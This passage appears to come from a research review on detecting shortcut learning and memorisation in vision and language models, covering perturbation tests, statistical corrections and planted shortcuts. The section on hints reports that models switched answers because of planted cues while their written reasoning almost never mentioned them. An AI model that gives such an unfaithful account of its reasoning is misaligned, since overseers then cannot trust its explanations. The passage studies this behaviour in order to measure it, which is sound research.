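In one original problem, the task is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both of the others. Three neighbours can present in six orders, but the middle person is second in only two of these, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

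Huang and colleagues used problems from both MATH's public training set and its separate test set. The last two columns of the table show the change in accuracy, in points, from the original problems to their simple versions.

| Model | Original | Simple | Hard | Change on simple version, training problems | Change on simple version, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | −0.6 | +2.6 |
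| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | −4.9 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | −7.9 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | −5.5 | −7.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | −9.8 | +1.7 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% | −25.0 | +2.6 |

This comparison helps distinguish memorisation from difficulty. If accuracy fell only because the simple versions were harder, it should fall for both groups of problems. MetaMath lost 25 points on versions of the training problems and none on versions of the test problems, which is strong evidence that it had memorised something specific to the training problems. Claude's accuracy fell about equally on both, so its drop needs another explanation, unless the test problems had also leaked into its training data. Differences of a few points mean little, because only 115 of the problems came from the test set.

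The drop on the hard versions is much weaker evidence of memorisation. Huang and colleagues designed these problems to require harder skills, so even a model with no memory of the originals should do worse. The mistakes are more informative. The researchers inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and estimated that 8 (40%) and 5 (25%) respectively came from memorised techniques or assumptions. These samples are small, and the cause of each error was a matter of judgement. For all but three models, fewer than 10% of wrong answers on the hard problems matched the answer to the original problem.

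Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. On the hard versions, this corrected some answers but made some right answers wrong, and most models gained less than 5 points. For the large models, the number of answers that became wrong was 18% to 40% of the number of errors they made without the example. This shows directly that a familiar solution can mislead a model, though some of the answers might have changed with any extra text.

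Some researchers check their edits with a language model instead of experts. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used Gemini to check maths problems with new numbers or new wording. Gemini's answer typically matched its answer to the original problem in fewer than 10% of cases when the numbers changed, and often in more than 95% when the wording changed. This shows that most edits changed or preserved the answer as intended, but not that each new answer in the key is correct.

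### Scrambled problems and typing errors

Some tests make a problem harder to read without changing the problem or its answer. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) scrambled competition problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the letters of every word or writing the text in a zigzag. A program verified that each scramble can be undone exactly, and the prompt explains how to undo it.

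GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely resilient, but the open models' average accuracy fell by up to 54%. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the scrambled prompts. Counting a refusal as a wrong answer makes it look like a failure to reason, as with GPT-4o's refusals when the medical images were missing. The open models' errors are also hard to interpret, because a model may be able to solve a problem but fail to unscramble it, or run out of space while trying, which Golikov and colleagues counted as a failure.

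Ordinary typing errors still affect strong models. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy in its thinking mode by 14.7 points, the largest such drop among the leading models tested. Accuracy fell most on grade-school maths. People can usually read through a few typos, so this sensitivity is a weakness, but it isn't evidence that the model had memorised the problems. A typo in an important word or number can also remove information the model needs.

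### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so a tester can check the reasoning as well as the answer. The tester asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option but doesn't change the correct answer. If the model switches to that option, the tester checks whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

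Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) used an influential version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. In others, the correct option in every worked example was "A". These cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models justified their wrong answers with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the cue. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

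Some answers would have changed even without a hint. Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions correctly, and the tester then adds a hint to each that points to a wrong option. The model switches to the hinted option in 150 cases and to each of the other two wrong options in 20. Instability alone probably produced about 20 of the 150 switches, and in those cases there was no influence from the hint for the model to mention in its reasoning. The other 130 or so are evidence that the hint affected the answer.

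Whether following a hint is a shortcut depends on the hint. The position of the right option in earlier examples is irrelevant to the question, so a model that relies on it is taking a shortcut. If the user claims to be an expert, it may be reasonable for the model to give their suggestion some weight, but if the model leaves the suggestion out of its reasoning, readers will still get a false picture of how it reached its answer.

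On easy questions, some 2026 models hardly respond to cues that invite them to defer to someone else's view. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), such cues left GPT-5.2's accuracy at 98% and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 98% to 94%. Mathematical errors inserted into the reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy more, from 99% to 92%, and the older GPT-4o-mini's from 98% to 73%. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), which includes counterintuitive probability problems, misleading suggestions noticeably lowered the accuracy of even the strong models. A hint may matter more when the model is less sure of the answer, so a test that uses only easy questions could miss the effect. These accuracy figures also don't show whether the models mentioned the suggestions in their reasoning.

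## Searching for shortcuts nobody has named

A tester would paste a bird onto a new background, or cut the silence out of a recording, only after suspecting that the model relies on the background or the silence. Some cues are hard to suspect because people don't notice them, such as the sound below 20 hertz in the music recordings. An automated search tries many perturbations and finds the ones that affect the model most.

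### One frequency at a time

A digital image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. Wide stripes (low frequencies) make up large areas of light and shade, and narrow ones (high frequencies) make up fine detail such as fur. A *frequency band* is a range of stripe widths. A Fourier transform calculates the strength of each pattern, so a program can remove some patterns by setting their strengths to zero and rebuilding the image.

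In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) looked for *frequency shortcuts*, small sets of frequencies that a network relies on to recognise a class. They first divided the frequencies into four bands, from B1 (lowest) to B4 (highest), and made four artificial datasets, each with a different special band.

| Class | Bands in its images |
|---|---|
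| C0 | All except the special band, plus a fixed pattern |
| C1 | All except the special band |
| C2 | All four |
| C3 | Only the special band |

The networks learned C3 first, even when it contained only the highest frequencies. The researchers then removed two bands from the test images. They reasoned that a network still able to recognise C2, which spans all the bands, was probably using a shortcut. With B1 or B4 as the special band, the share of C2 images the networks recognised changed by only one percentage point.

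This reasoning is doubtful, because C2 is the only class that contains both the special band and another one. If the special band is B1, an image with both B1 and B4 must belong to C2. A network could therefore identify the class from two bands if one of them was the special band.

For natural images, Wang and colleagues used ten ImageNet classes and removed single frequencies instead of whole bands:

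1. Remove one frequency from the images of a class and record how much the network's loss, or prediction error, rises.
2. Restore that frequency and repeat the test with each of the others.
3. Rank the frequencies by the rise in loss and select the top 5%.
4. Filter the test images of all ten classes to keep only those frequencies, then run the network again.

They infer a shortcut if the network still recognises many images of the class and also assigns many images of other classes to it.

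| Network | Class | Recognised, unfiltered | Recognised, top 5% only | Other classes' images given this label, top 5% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Zebra | 96% | 80% | 11.8% |
| ResNet18 | Container ship | 94% | 54% | 18.9% |
| ResNet18 | Ox | 92% | 2% | 3.1% |
| ResNet18, trained on restyled images | Siamese cat | 96% | 98% | 54.7% |
| VGG16 | Container ship | 96% | 70% | 42.0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that ResNet18 uses shortcuts to recognize zebras and container ships. Training on images with altered textures removed both shortcuts but produced a new one for Siamese cats, apparently based on shape.

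The filtered images look nothing like photographs, which makes the familiarity assumption doubtful. A network may tend to give strange images the same label, as ResNet-50 did when it labelled photographs with missing squares "crossword puzzle". That would raise the values in both of the last two columns. Keeping a random 5% of frequencies would be a useful control, because the network should give those images that label about as often.

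### Sets of frequencies

Removing one frequency at a time can miss frequencies that substitute for each other, like the water and the photographer's tag in the invented example. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) therefore searches for sets of frequencies. The search divides the frequencies into large patches, tries many random selections of 60% of the patches, and keeps the selections that give the lowest loss. It then repeats this inside those selections with smaller patches. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain ($0.6^6\approx0.047$).

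On the same ten classes, ResNet18 recognised 90% of ox images from the new set of frequencies, compared with 2% from the old one. For airliners, the figures were 88% and 8%. Six classes passed the researchers' 60% threshold for a strong shortcut, up from two. The search is also fast enough for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, taking 220 hours instead of an estimated 8,500.

But the program selects whichever sets of frequencies work best, so the result, as with deflation, is the best of many attempts. It shows that a small set can be enough, but not that the network depends on that set in ordinary photographs. The threshold also counts only images of the class itself, so a network that labelled every filtered image "ox" would score 100%.

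### Words and phrases

A separate team, Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, search for single words that act as shortcuts:

1. Run a BERT classifier on a dataset and record its attention scores, which indicate how much weight the model gives each word. Average the scores for each word, with a penalty for rare words.
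2. Run the same classifier on a second dataset and look for words that are much more important in one than in the other. "Good" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews.
3. Replace each suspected word with near-synonyms and measure the change in accuracy. Discard the words for which it changes little.

The third step accounts for legitimate evidence that is specific to one kind of review, such as "delicious" for restaurants and "ambitious" for films. To check the results, three crowd workers judged whether each word determined the sentiment of sentences containing it. The table shows what share of the top 50 words they considered shortcuts.

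| Reviews | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurants and other businesses (Yelp) | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Each step helps or does no harm, but in the film reviews, people still considered about two-thirds of the words the method finally selected to be real evidence. The method did better on biographies of surgeons and physicians, which other researchers had skewed so that gender predicted occupation. Its top 50 words included nine of the 12 gendered words on a list made in advance.

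Replacing a word with a near-synonym can make the text ungrammatical. In one kitchen review, changing "bread" to "loaf" flipped the prediction from negative to positive, but it also produced "keep loaf I made fresh". Near-synonyms can also differ in sentiment, as "cheap" and "inexpensive" do, in which case a changed prediction may be correct.

*Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) also looks for combinations of words. Its program masks the words of a text one by one, starting with the least important, until the predicted label flips. The words left just before the flip are the *trigger*. For example, a text that the model labels "negative" might shrink to "don't like".

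They then estimate how general the pattern is. Let $E(w)$ be the texts in a second dataset that contain the trigger $w$, and let $f(x)$ be the model's label for text $x$. The *generality* of the pattern "$w$ leads to label $l$" is

$$g=\frac{100}{|E(w)|}\sum_{x\in E(w)}\mathbf{1}[f(x)=l]$$

The program reports a pattern as a shortcut if it meets three conditions. The pattern's generality must be above 50%. When the model predicts that label for texts with the trigger in the original data, it must be right more than 70% of the time. In the second dataset, the model's F-score must be more than 5 points lower on texts with the trigger than on the whole dataset. The table shows some patterns the program found in two RoBERTa models, one for natural language inference and one for sentiment.

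| Trigger | Label | Generality | Predictions right in original data | Difference in F-score, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "never" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 80.3% | 99.3% | −9.0 |
| "not" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 55.0% | 94.5% | −55.6 |
| "soon" in the hypothesis | Neutral | 64.1% | 100.0% | −6.5 |
| "worst" | Negative | 97.5% | 81.7% | −25.4 |
| "Excellent" | Positive | 96.2% | 100.0% | −7.2 |

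Negation was already a known shortcut, but "soon" was new. Generality doesn't measure a word's effect, because nobody edits the texts in the second dataset. If 97% of reviews containing "worst" were negative, a perfect model would have a generality of 97%. To measure the word's effect, the tester would have to remove it and see whether the label changes.

### Deciding which finds are spurious

These searches identify what a model may be using, but a further criterion has to decide whether it should be using it. The frequency studies treat a cue as a shortcut if a narrow part of the input is enough for recognition. But some classes really do have a narrow cue. At the strictest threshold, 90%, the only one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes that Wang and colleagues flagged for ResNet18 was "window screen". A window screen is a fine, regular mesh, so a network that recognises one by its mesh is arguably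 doing the task correctly. (It recognised only 66% of the unfiltered images, compared with 94% of the filtered ones, so the rest of the photograph seems to get in the way.)

The text methods rely more on instability across datasets. Haraguchi and colleagues' program uses this criterion to flag "worst", even though the word is evidence of a negative opinion. They argue that the word is necessary but not sufficient, because many neutral reviews contain both praise and complaints. That is a fair criticism of a model that ignores the rest of the review, but the word is still relevant.

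Testing for instability across datasets can also miss a shortcut. *UNMASK* points out that datasets made with the same annotation procedure can share the same biases, so a shortcut present in both would look genuine. The result also depends on which second dataset is chosen. In the 2025 frequency study, classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on corrupted photographs, which keep most of their texture, but worse on paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

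Human judgement avoids these problems but has others. The crowd workers confirmed "recycled" as a shortcut in film reviews, but a critic who calls a plot recycled is usually complaining, so the word is real evidence of a negative review. People may also bring the wrong expectations to an unfamiliar field. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) argues that "texture bias" counts as a shortcut only if shape is the right cue. In images of tissue samples or textiles, fine texture carries most of the evidence, and the study found that networks used coarse, low-frequency features as shortcuts instead.

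*UNMASK* tries to avoid the question by requiring every edit to remove the cue while preserving the correct label. In a check of 100 edits, 94 did so. Yet its list of spurious features for detecting toxic comments includes insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them, often together with other listed cues, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. If the edited comments were no longer toxic, the drop was correct, so the assumption that a cue is irrelevant still depends on someone deciding what should count as toxic.

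### Language models that propose cues

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 use language models to suggest cues and edit the inputs. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built an agent that tests its hypotheses about a vision model by generating and editing images. The agent reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classroom backgrounds, and that the object detector YOLOv8 recognises pedestrians partly by crosswalks.

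Li and colleagues also tested the agent on artificial models with known cues. When a model needed two cues together, the agent found both in 80% of cases. When either cue was enough, it found both in only 20%, probably because it stopped after finding one. There were only five models of each kind, but the gap fits the earlier example of redundant cues. The agent also did worse on models with unusual associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to men. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's priors may bias the agent's search.

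In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that language models leave out of their written reasoning. For each of three tasks (hiring, lending and university admissions), a language model read 30 inputs and proposed concepts that might affect the decision. The method then edited the inputs to make each concept more or less prominent. Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and two Gemma models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. The researchers leave it to the user to decide which of these influences are legitimate.

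Other systems examine models that score text:

- Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, often favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content.
- *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from 50 pairs of responses and identified six possible biases in another reward model.
- *BiasScope* (2026) asks language-model judges to explain their mistakes, has a second model infer possible biases, and keeps only those that a perturbation test confirms.

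A language model's proposal needs no justification if a sound test follows it. But these systems can test only the cues that a model proposes, so failing to find a shortcut is still weak evidence that none exists.

### False finds

The more perturbations a search tries, the more will seem to matter by chance. Suppose it tests 200 cues, of which the model uses 10, and counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. If the test detects 80% of the real cues, it reports 8 of them. It also reports about 5% of the other 190, which is 9 or 10 cues, so the model doesn't use more than half of the cues reported.

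The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.025% here. This keeps the chance of even one false find at 5% or less. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and limits the expected share of reported finds that are false.

Arcuschin and colleagues combine the Bonferroni correction with McNemar's test, which counts only decisions that flip. Let $b$ be the number of applications approved only with the concept, and $c$ the number approved only without it. If the concept has no effect, the two should be about equal. A common form of the test calculates

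$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

In an invented example with 2,500 applications, $b$ is 120 and $c$ is 80, so the result is 8. Chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 0.5% of the time. A tester who suspected only one concept could report this effect of 1.6 points, but a tester searching over 200 concepts would have to discard it. Like the average effect, the test misses effects that cancel out.

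UNMASK tested 172 cues against three labels in natural language inference, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to correct for multiple tests. Without a correction, those 516 tests would produce about 26 false associations if none were real. UNMASK then repeated the tests on separate data and selected ten cues. Edits to the inputs confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six.

Strict tests can also reject real cues. The cue that failed for both models pairs a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. Removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the cues that UNMASK confirmed for BERT. The cue occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm it.

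Statistical corrections cannot fix an edit that changes more than the concept being tested. With thousands of inputs, even a small side effect becomes statistically significant. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore had a language model check the edits, and it rejected 42% of the proposed concepts because their edits also changed something else. When they secretly instructed a model to be biased, their method found the bias in 34 of 40 cases.

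Repeated attempts create the same problem even when a search reports only one cue. Li and colleagues' agent can revise its explanation up to ten times, stopping when its predictions fit the model well enough. Suppose each check uses 20 images and requires at least 15 correct predictions of a high or low score. An explanation that predicts no better than guessing would pass about 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten independent explanations like this would pass is 19%. The tester should therefore check the final explanation again on images not used in the search.

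## Checking the test with controls, planted shortcuts and graded changes

Repeating a test on new images guards against chance findings, but a faulty edit will have the same side effects on the new images as on the old ones. A tester can look for such faults by comparing the edit with one that should make no difference, or by running the test on a model with a known shortcut.

### Matched controls

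A *matched control* is an edit of the same kind and size as the test edit, but it leaves the suspected cue in place. If the tester moves a gull from a lake to a forest, the control is the same gull on a different lake, similar to Xiao and colleagues' use of backgrounds from the same class. For text, *Auditing Failure Attribution* tests whether a language-model judge relies on the wording of an AI agent's faulty step. It paraphrases that step and, as a control, a different one. If the wording matters, paraphrasing the faulty step should lower the judge's accuracy, but paraphrasing the other step should not.

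A control can look reasonable and still be too weak. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, edits images to find which cues a classifier uses, then retrains the classifier on the edited images. The test measures the change in the *margin*, how far the classifier's raw score for one label exceeds its score for the alternatives. In one run on Waterbirds, changing the background lowered the margin by 9.89 on average. Of the planned controls, a slight blur lowered it by only 2.99 and a small change in brightness by 0.01.

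This is not decisive, because a large edit can lower the margin even if it keeps the cue. Alavi later tried placebos, such as replacing a background with another of the same type or moving a watermark without removing it. When the only controls were blur and brightness, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebos. Alavi had chosen images with extreme margins, which almost any large edit moves back towards the middle. With placebos as the control, all the findings from the first round of testing survived. No placebo passed, but that is less informative because one placebo should rarely beat another.

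### An invented paired example

In the earlier invented example, a background swap changed 180 of 1,000 predictions and a control edit changed 120. To analyse these results properly, the tester needs to know how often both edits changed the prediction for the same photograph. Suppose the counts are as follows.

| | Control changes the prediction | Control does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap changes the prediction | 90 | 90 | 180 |
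| Swap does not | 30 | 790 | 820 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test compares the $b=90$ photographs whose prediction changed only after the swap with the $c=30$ where it changed only after the control:

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{60^2}{120}=30$$

Chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in ten million tries. With $n=1{,}000$ photographs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference between the flip rates is

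$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives 6.0 ± 2.1 percentage points, or 3.9 to 8.1. If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of photographs, the interval would be wider, from 2.9 to 9.1.

The counts also narrow the earlier range of 6% to 30% to 12%, because the two edited versions get different labels in $90+30=120$ photographs. Some of these differences may come from the particular scenes, for example if one is darker. The tester can learn more from the direction of the differences. In each such pair, either both labels match their backgrounds or neither does. If 100 pairs match and 20 do not, McNemar's test gives a statistic of 53, which is stronger evidence that the classifier associates water with waterbirds.

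When few predictions change, the tester should calculate the probability exactly. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) simulated 19 scientific searches that had settled on the wrong region. One new observation near the better region corrected 13 of them. In matched simulations where the original choice was right, the same kind of observation never changed it. If changes were equally likely in both settings, the chance of all 13 occurring in the same setting would be $2\times(1/2)^{13}$, or 0.000244, the value the paper reports.

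These calculations assume that the photographs are independent. Editing each photograph ten times does not give ten times as much independent evidence. The choice of photographs also affects the average. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) keeps only images where removing a cue lowers the score for the predicted label by a set amount. That suits its aim of tracing a cue's influence through a network's layers, but an average over these images would overstate how much the model usually relies on the cue.

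The tester should also check a random sample of the edits. If a sample of 50 has no faults, the share of faulty edits overall could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/50}$, or 5.8%, with 95% confidence. Alavi uses this limit to correct flip rates. Suppose the tester in the invented example checks 50 swaps and finds no faults, but 5.8% of all the swaps are faulty. The flip rate among the sound swaps could then range from $(0.18-0.058)/0.942$, or 13.0%, if every faulty swap changed the prediction, to $0.18/0.942$, or 19.1%, if none did. The lower figure matters more to a tester who wants to claim that a shortcut exists.

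### Evidence, contradiction and fragility

Some perturbation methods reveal an image gradually and average the model's responses along the way. A large average may then come from responses to partly revealed images. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) separates these responses from the effect of the feature itself.

The method starts with two images that differ in one feature, $x^+$ and $x^-$, and reveals both in step from the same uninformative image, such as a blur. If $q$ is the model's score, the response at stage $t$ is

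$$r(t)=q(x^+(t))-q(x^-(t))$$

The final response, $d$, is the ordinary difference between the complete images. If $d$ is large enough to matter, responses with the same sign as $d$ count as *evidence* and those with the opposite sign count as *contradiction*. If $d$ is negligible, every response counts as *fragility*. These three quantities add up to the average size of the response.

The invented photographs in this table all have an average response of 0.30, and the threshold for $d$ is 0.02.

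| Photograph | Early | Middle | Complete | Evidence | Contradiction | Fragility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | +0.50 | +0.39 | +0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Lei You applied the method to 72 image classifiers, using photographs of the same object on different backgrounds. Among cases whose average responses differed by at most 5%, the largest of the three parts matched a separately measured behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the average alone. The 35.0% is close to guessing because the average can't distinguish between the three behaviours in these cases. Some of the 96.4% agreement is built in, because both the fragility score and the behaviour used to check it require $d$ to be negligible.

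A second experiment shows more clearly why it is useful to separate evidence from fragility. Lei You kept the models and the complete images the same but revealed the images patch by patch instead of all at once. The average response rose by nearly 80%, but evidence barely changed and fragility more than quadrupled. A tester looking only at the average might have concluded that the models relied more on the background.

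Fragility alone does not identify the cause, which could be unfamiliar images or a score close to a decision boundary. The method also still needs a matched control, because it would count a model's response to a rough edge in the complete edited image as evidence. The plain difference between complete images was slightly better than the evidence score at finding images where the model relied on the background, with an AUC of 0.960 against 0.930. This was to be expected, because Lei You had defined that reliance by comparing complete images.

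### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can use a matched control to check the edit. To check whether the whole test gives the right result, they can plant a shortcut in one model and compare it with a model that lacks the shortcut. Weng and colleagues did this with pacemakers, and Reber and colleagues did something similar by adding typos to reviews.

Zhang and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on ordinary images, then continued training with a faint 4 × 4 marker in the corner of every automobile picture. To test the network, they added the marker to 9,000 pictures of other things. Averaged over five training runs, the flip rate was 0.335, compared with 0.012 for the network before it was trained with the marker.

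The gap is large partly because the researchers chose a marker strong enough to raise the flip rate by at least 0.30 in preliminary runs. Those runs are more informative about the measure's sensitivity, because markers of strength 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 raised the flip rate by 0.127, 0.327 and 0.418, so the measure also detected a weaker shortcut. The marked network also had more training, so a network trained for just as long without the marker would have been a closer comparison.

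The result also shows that a flip rate can differ from the share of predictions that depend on a cue. Adding the marker changed the network's label for about a third of the other pictures, but the network recognised only 48.3% of automobiles without the marker.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the shortcut away with 50 extra pictures to see whether the flip rate would fall. About half were non-automobiles with the marker, and the rest were ordinary automobiles. The flip rate fell by 0.234. With the same pictures but no markers, it fell by only 0.087, so most of the improvement came from breaking the link between marker and label. The difference was in the same direction in all five runs, which gives a one-sided p-value of $(1/2)^5$, or 0.031, the smallest value this kind of test can give with five runs.

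Researchers can also vary how often the marker appears. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a coloured square to a growing share of the dog pictures in the training data. The larger the share, the less accurately the model classified ships with the same square.

Planting several cues can expose a weakness in the measure. Alavi trained networks to tell cats from dogs with eight redundant cues, including a coloured tint and a border. Changing one cue rarely changed the predicted label, because the other seven still indicated the same animal. A test based on flip rates found none of the cues in three of five runs, while a test based on margins found all eight.

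### Planted shortcuts in images and text

*Modality attribution* measures how much each kind of input, such as image or text, contributes to a prediction. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, use it to look for shortcuts. Their method searches for a small edit of the image and text that changes the prediction. It then scores the original prediction with every combination of original and edited parts. Let $s_{11}$ be the log-odds with both parts original, $s_{10}$ with only the image original, $s_{01}$ with only the text original and $s_{00}$ with neither. The image contributes $s_{10}-s_{00}$ and the text contributes $s_{01}-s_{00}$. Subtracting both from the total change leaves the interaction, the part of the effect that neither original part produces alone:

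$$(s_{11}-s_{00})-(s_{10}-s_{00})-(s_{01}-s_{00})$$ In an invented case, the log-odds are 3 with both parts original, 2 with only the image, −1.5 with only the text and −2 with neither. The image contributes 4, the text 0.5 and the interaction 0.5, so the image accounts for 80% of the total.

The method flags a prediction only if its contributions are unusual compared with those for a reference set of inputs, because a high share for the image may simply mean that the image contains the best evidence.

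Hasić and colleagues planted a corner marker in pictures of digits, a line of text that revealed the digit, and a hospital marker in chest X-rays. At their main threshold, the method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms.

The samples were very small. Each group started with 15 digits or 10 X-rays, and the researchers kept only the shortcut cases where the classifier had demonstrably followed the shortcut. The percentages for the digits are consistent with 12 image cases and 14 text cases, each run three times. A test that flags 12 out of 12 cases could still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, and one that raises no false alarms on 15 digits could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 22%.

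The planted cues were also rare, appearing in 2% of the digit inputs and 6% of the X-ray studies. Their rarity matters because the method looks for unusual predictions, so it may miss common shortcuts, as Hasić and colleagues warn. If 95% of waterbirds appear against water, for example, relying on the water is the usual pattern.

### Do planted markers resemble natural shortcuts?

A corner marker is easy to detect because it looks the same in every picture, carries no information about the object, and disappears completely when the tester removes it. By contrast, a natural cue may spread across the image, vary from case to case, and overlap with legitimate evidence.

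Alavi's experiments show how much the quality of the edit can matter. The table gives worst-group accuracy after retraining on edited images. The exact edits use the known layers of composite images, and the others come from a generative editor. The CelebA figures come from retraining only the last layer.

| Dataset and spurious features | No edits | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
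| Birds, with background and watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds, with background | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars, with background and nearby object | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA hair colour, with gender | 43.5% | None available | 42.8% |

On the composite images, the generated edits rarely damaged the object, but only 14% to 43% of those that passed the automatic checks changed the type of background, so the effectiveness assumption usually failed. These figures measure how well retraining repaired the shortcut, not how well a test detected it. However, an edit that leaves the type of background unchanged can also hide a shortcut from a test.

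Failing to detect a crude marker is more informative than detecting one. A test that misses such an easy shortcut will probably miss harder ones, but detecting it doesn't show that the test will work when the tester has to edit inputs with a less reliable tool.

Testers can make planted shortcuts more realistic. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) adds faint noise across whole images to imitate the effects of scanners. Zhang and colleagues planted a shortcut without altering any pixels, by selecting chest X-rays so that every enlarged heart in the training data appeared in a front-to-back view and every normal chest in a back-to-front view. The trained network got 98.2% of test images right when the view matched this pattern and 39.6% when it did not. A tester could use such a network to check an image editor that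 changes the view, because the view is a natural cue and only its link with the disease is artificial.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

A diagnosis can legitimately depend in part on attributes such as age, because many diseases are more common in older patients. A test that expects no change may therefore give a false alarm. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, developed ShorT for such cases. They count the use of an attribute as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance.

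ShorT leaves the images alone. The tester trains many versions of the model that encode the attribute more or less strongly, and checks whether unfairness rises with the encoding:

1. Add a second output to the network, which predicts the attribute from the same internal features as the diagnosis.
2. Train both outputs together, but multiply the attribute's influence on the shared features by a number $\lambda$.
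3. Freeze the features and train a simple predictor to recover the attribute from them. Its accuracy measures how strongly the model encodes the attribute.
4. Measure unfairness as the difference in error rates between groups of patients.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across all the models.

The second step is called *gradient scaling*. If $\theta$ stands for the parameters that produce the shared features, $\eta$ for the step size and $L$ for the error on each task, a simple form of the update is

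$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{disease}}+\lambda\nabla_\theta L_{\text{attribute}}\right)$$

A positive $\lambda$ encourages the features to carry more information about the attribute, and a negative one discourages it. Zero gives ordinary training.

Brown and colleagues applied this to models that detect cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, in chest X-rays. The attribute was patients' self-reported race (Black or White). The researchers trained five models with each of 25 values of $\lambda$. Across 123 of these 125 models, stronger encoding of race correlated with greater unfairness (correlation 0.469, p < 0.001). Some models were fairer than the ordinary one and performed just as well, so the ordinary model's encoding of race did not seem necessary for good performance.

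To check the method, they used fluid around the lungs (effusion) as the disease and age as the attribute. They removed some patients from the training data to strengthen the link between age and disease, and others to eliminate it. For every correlation in the table, a positive value means that stronger encoding goes with more unfairness.

| Task and attribute | Training data | Correlation | p-value |
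|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | Original | 0.224 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, age | Link strengthened | 0.668 | < 0.001 |
| Effusion, age | Link removed | −0.116 | 0.218 |
| Cardiomegaly, race | Original | 0.469 | < 0.001 |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.177 | 0.075 |

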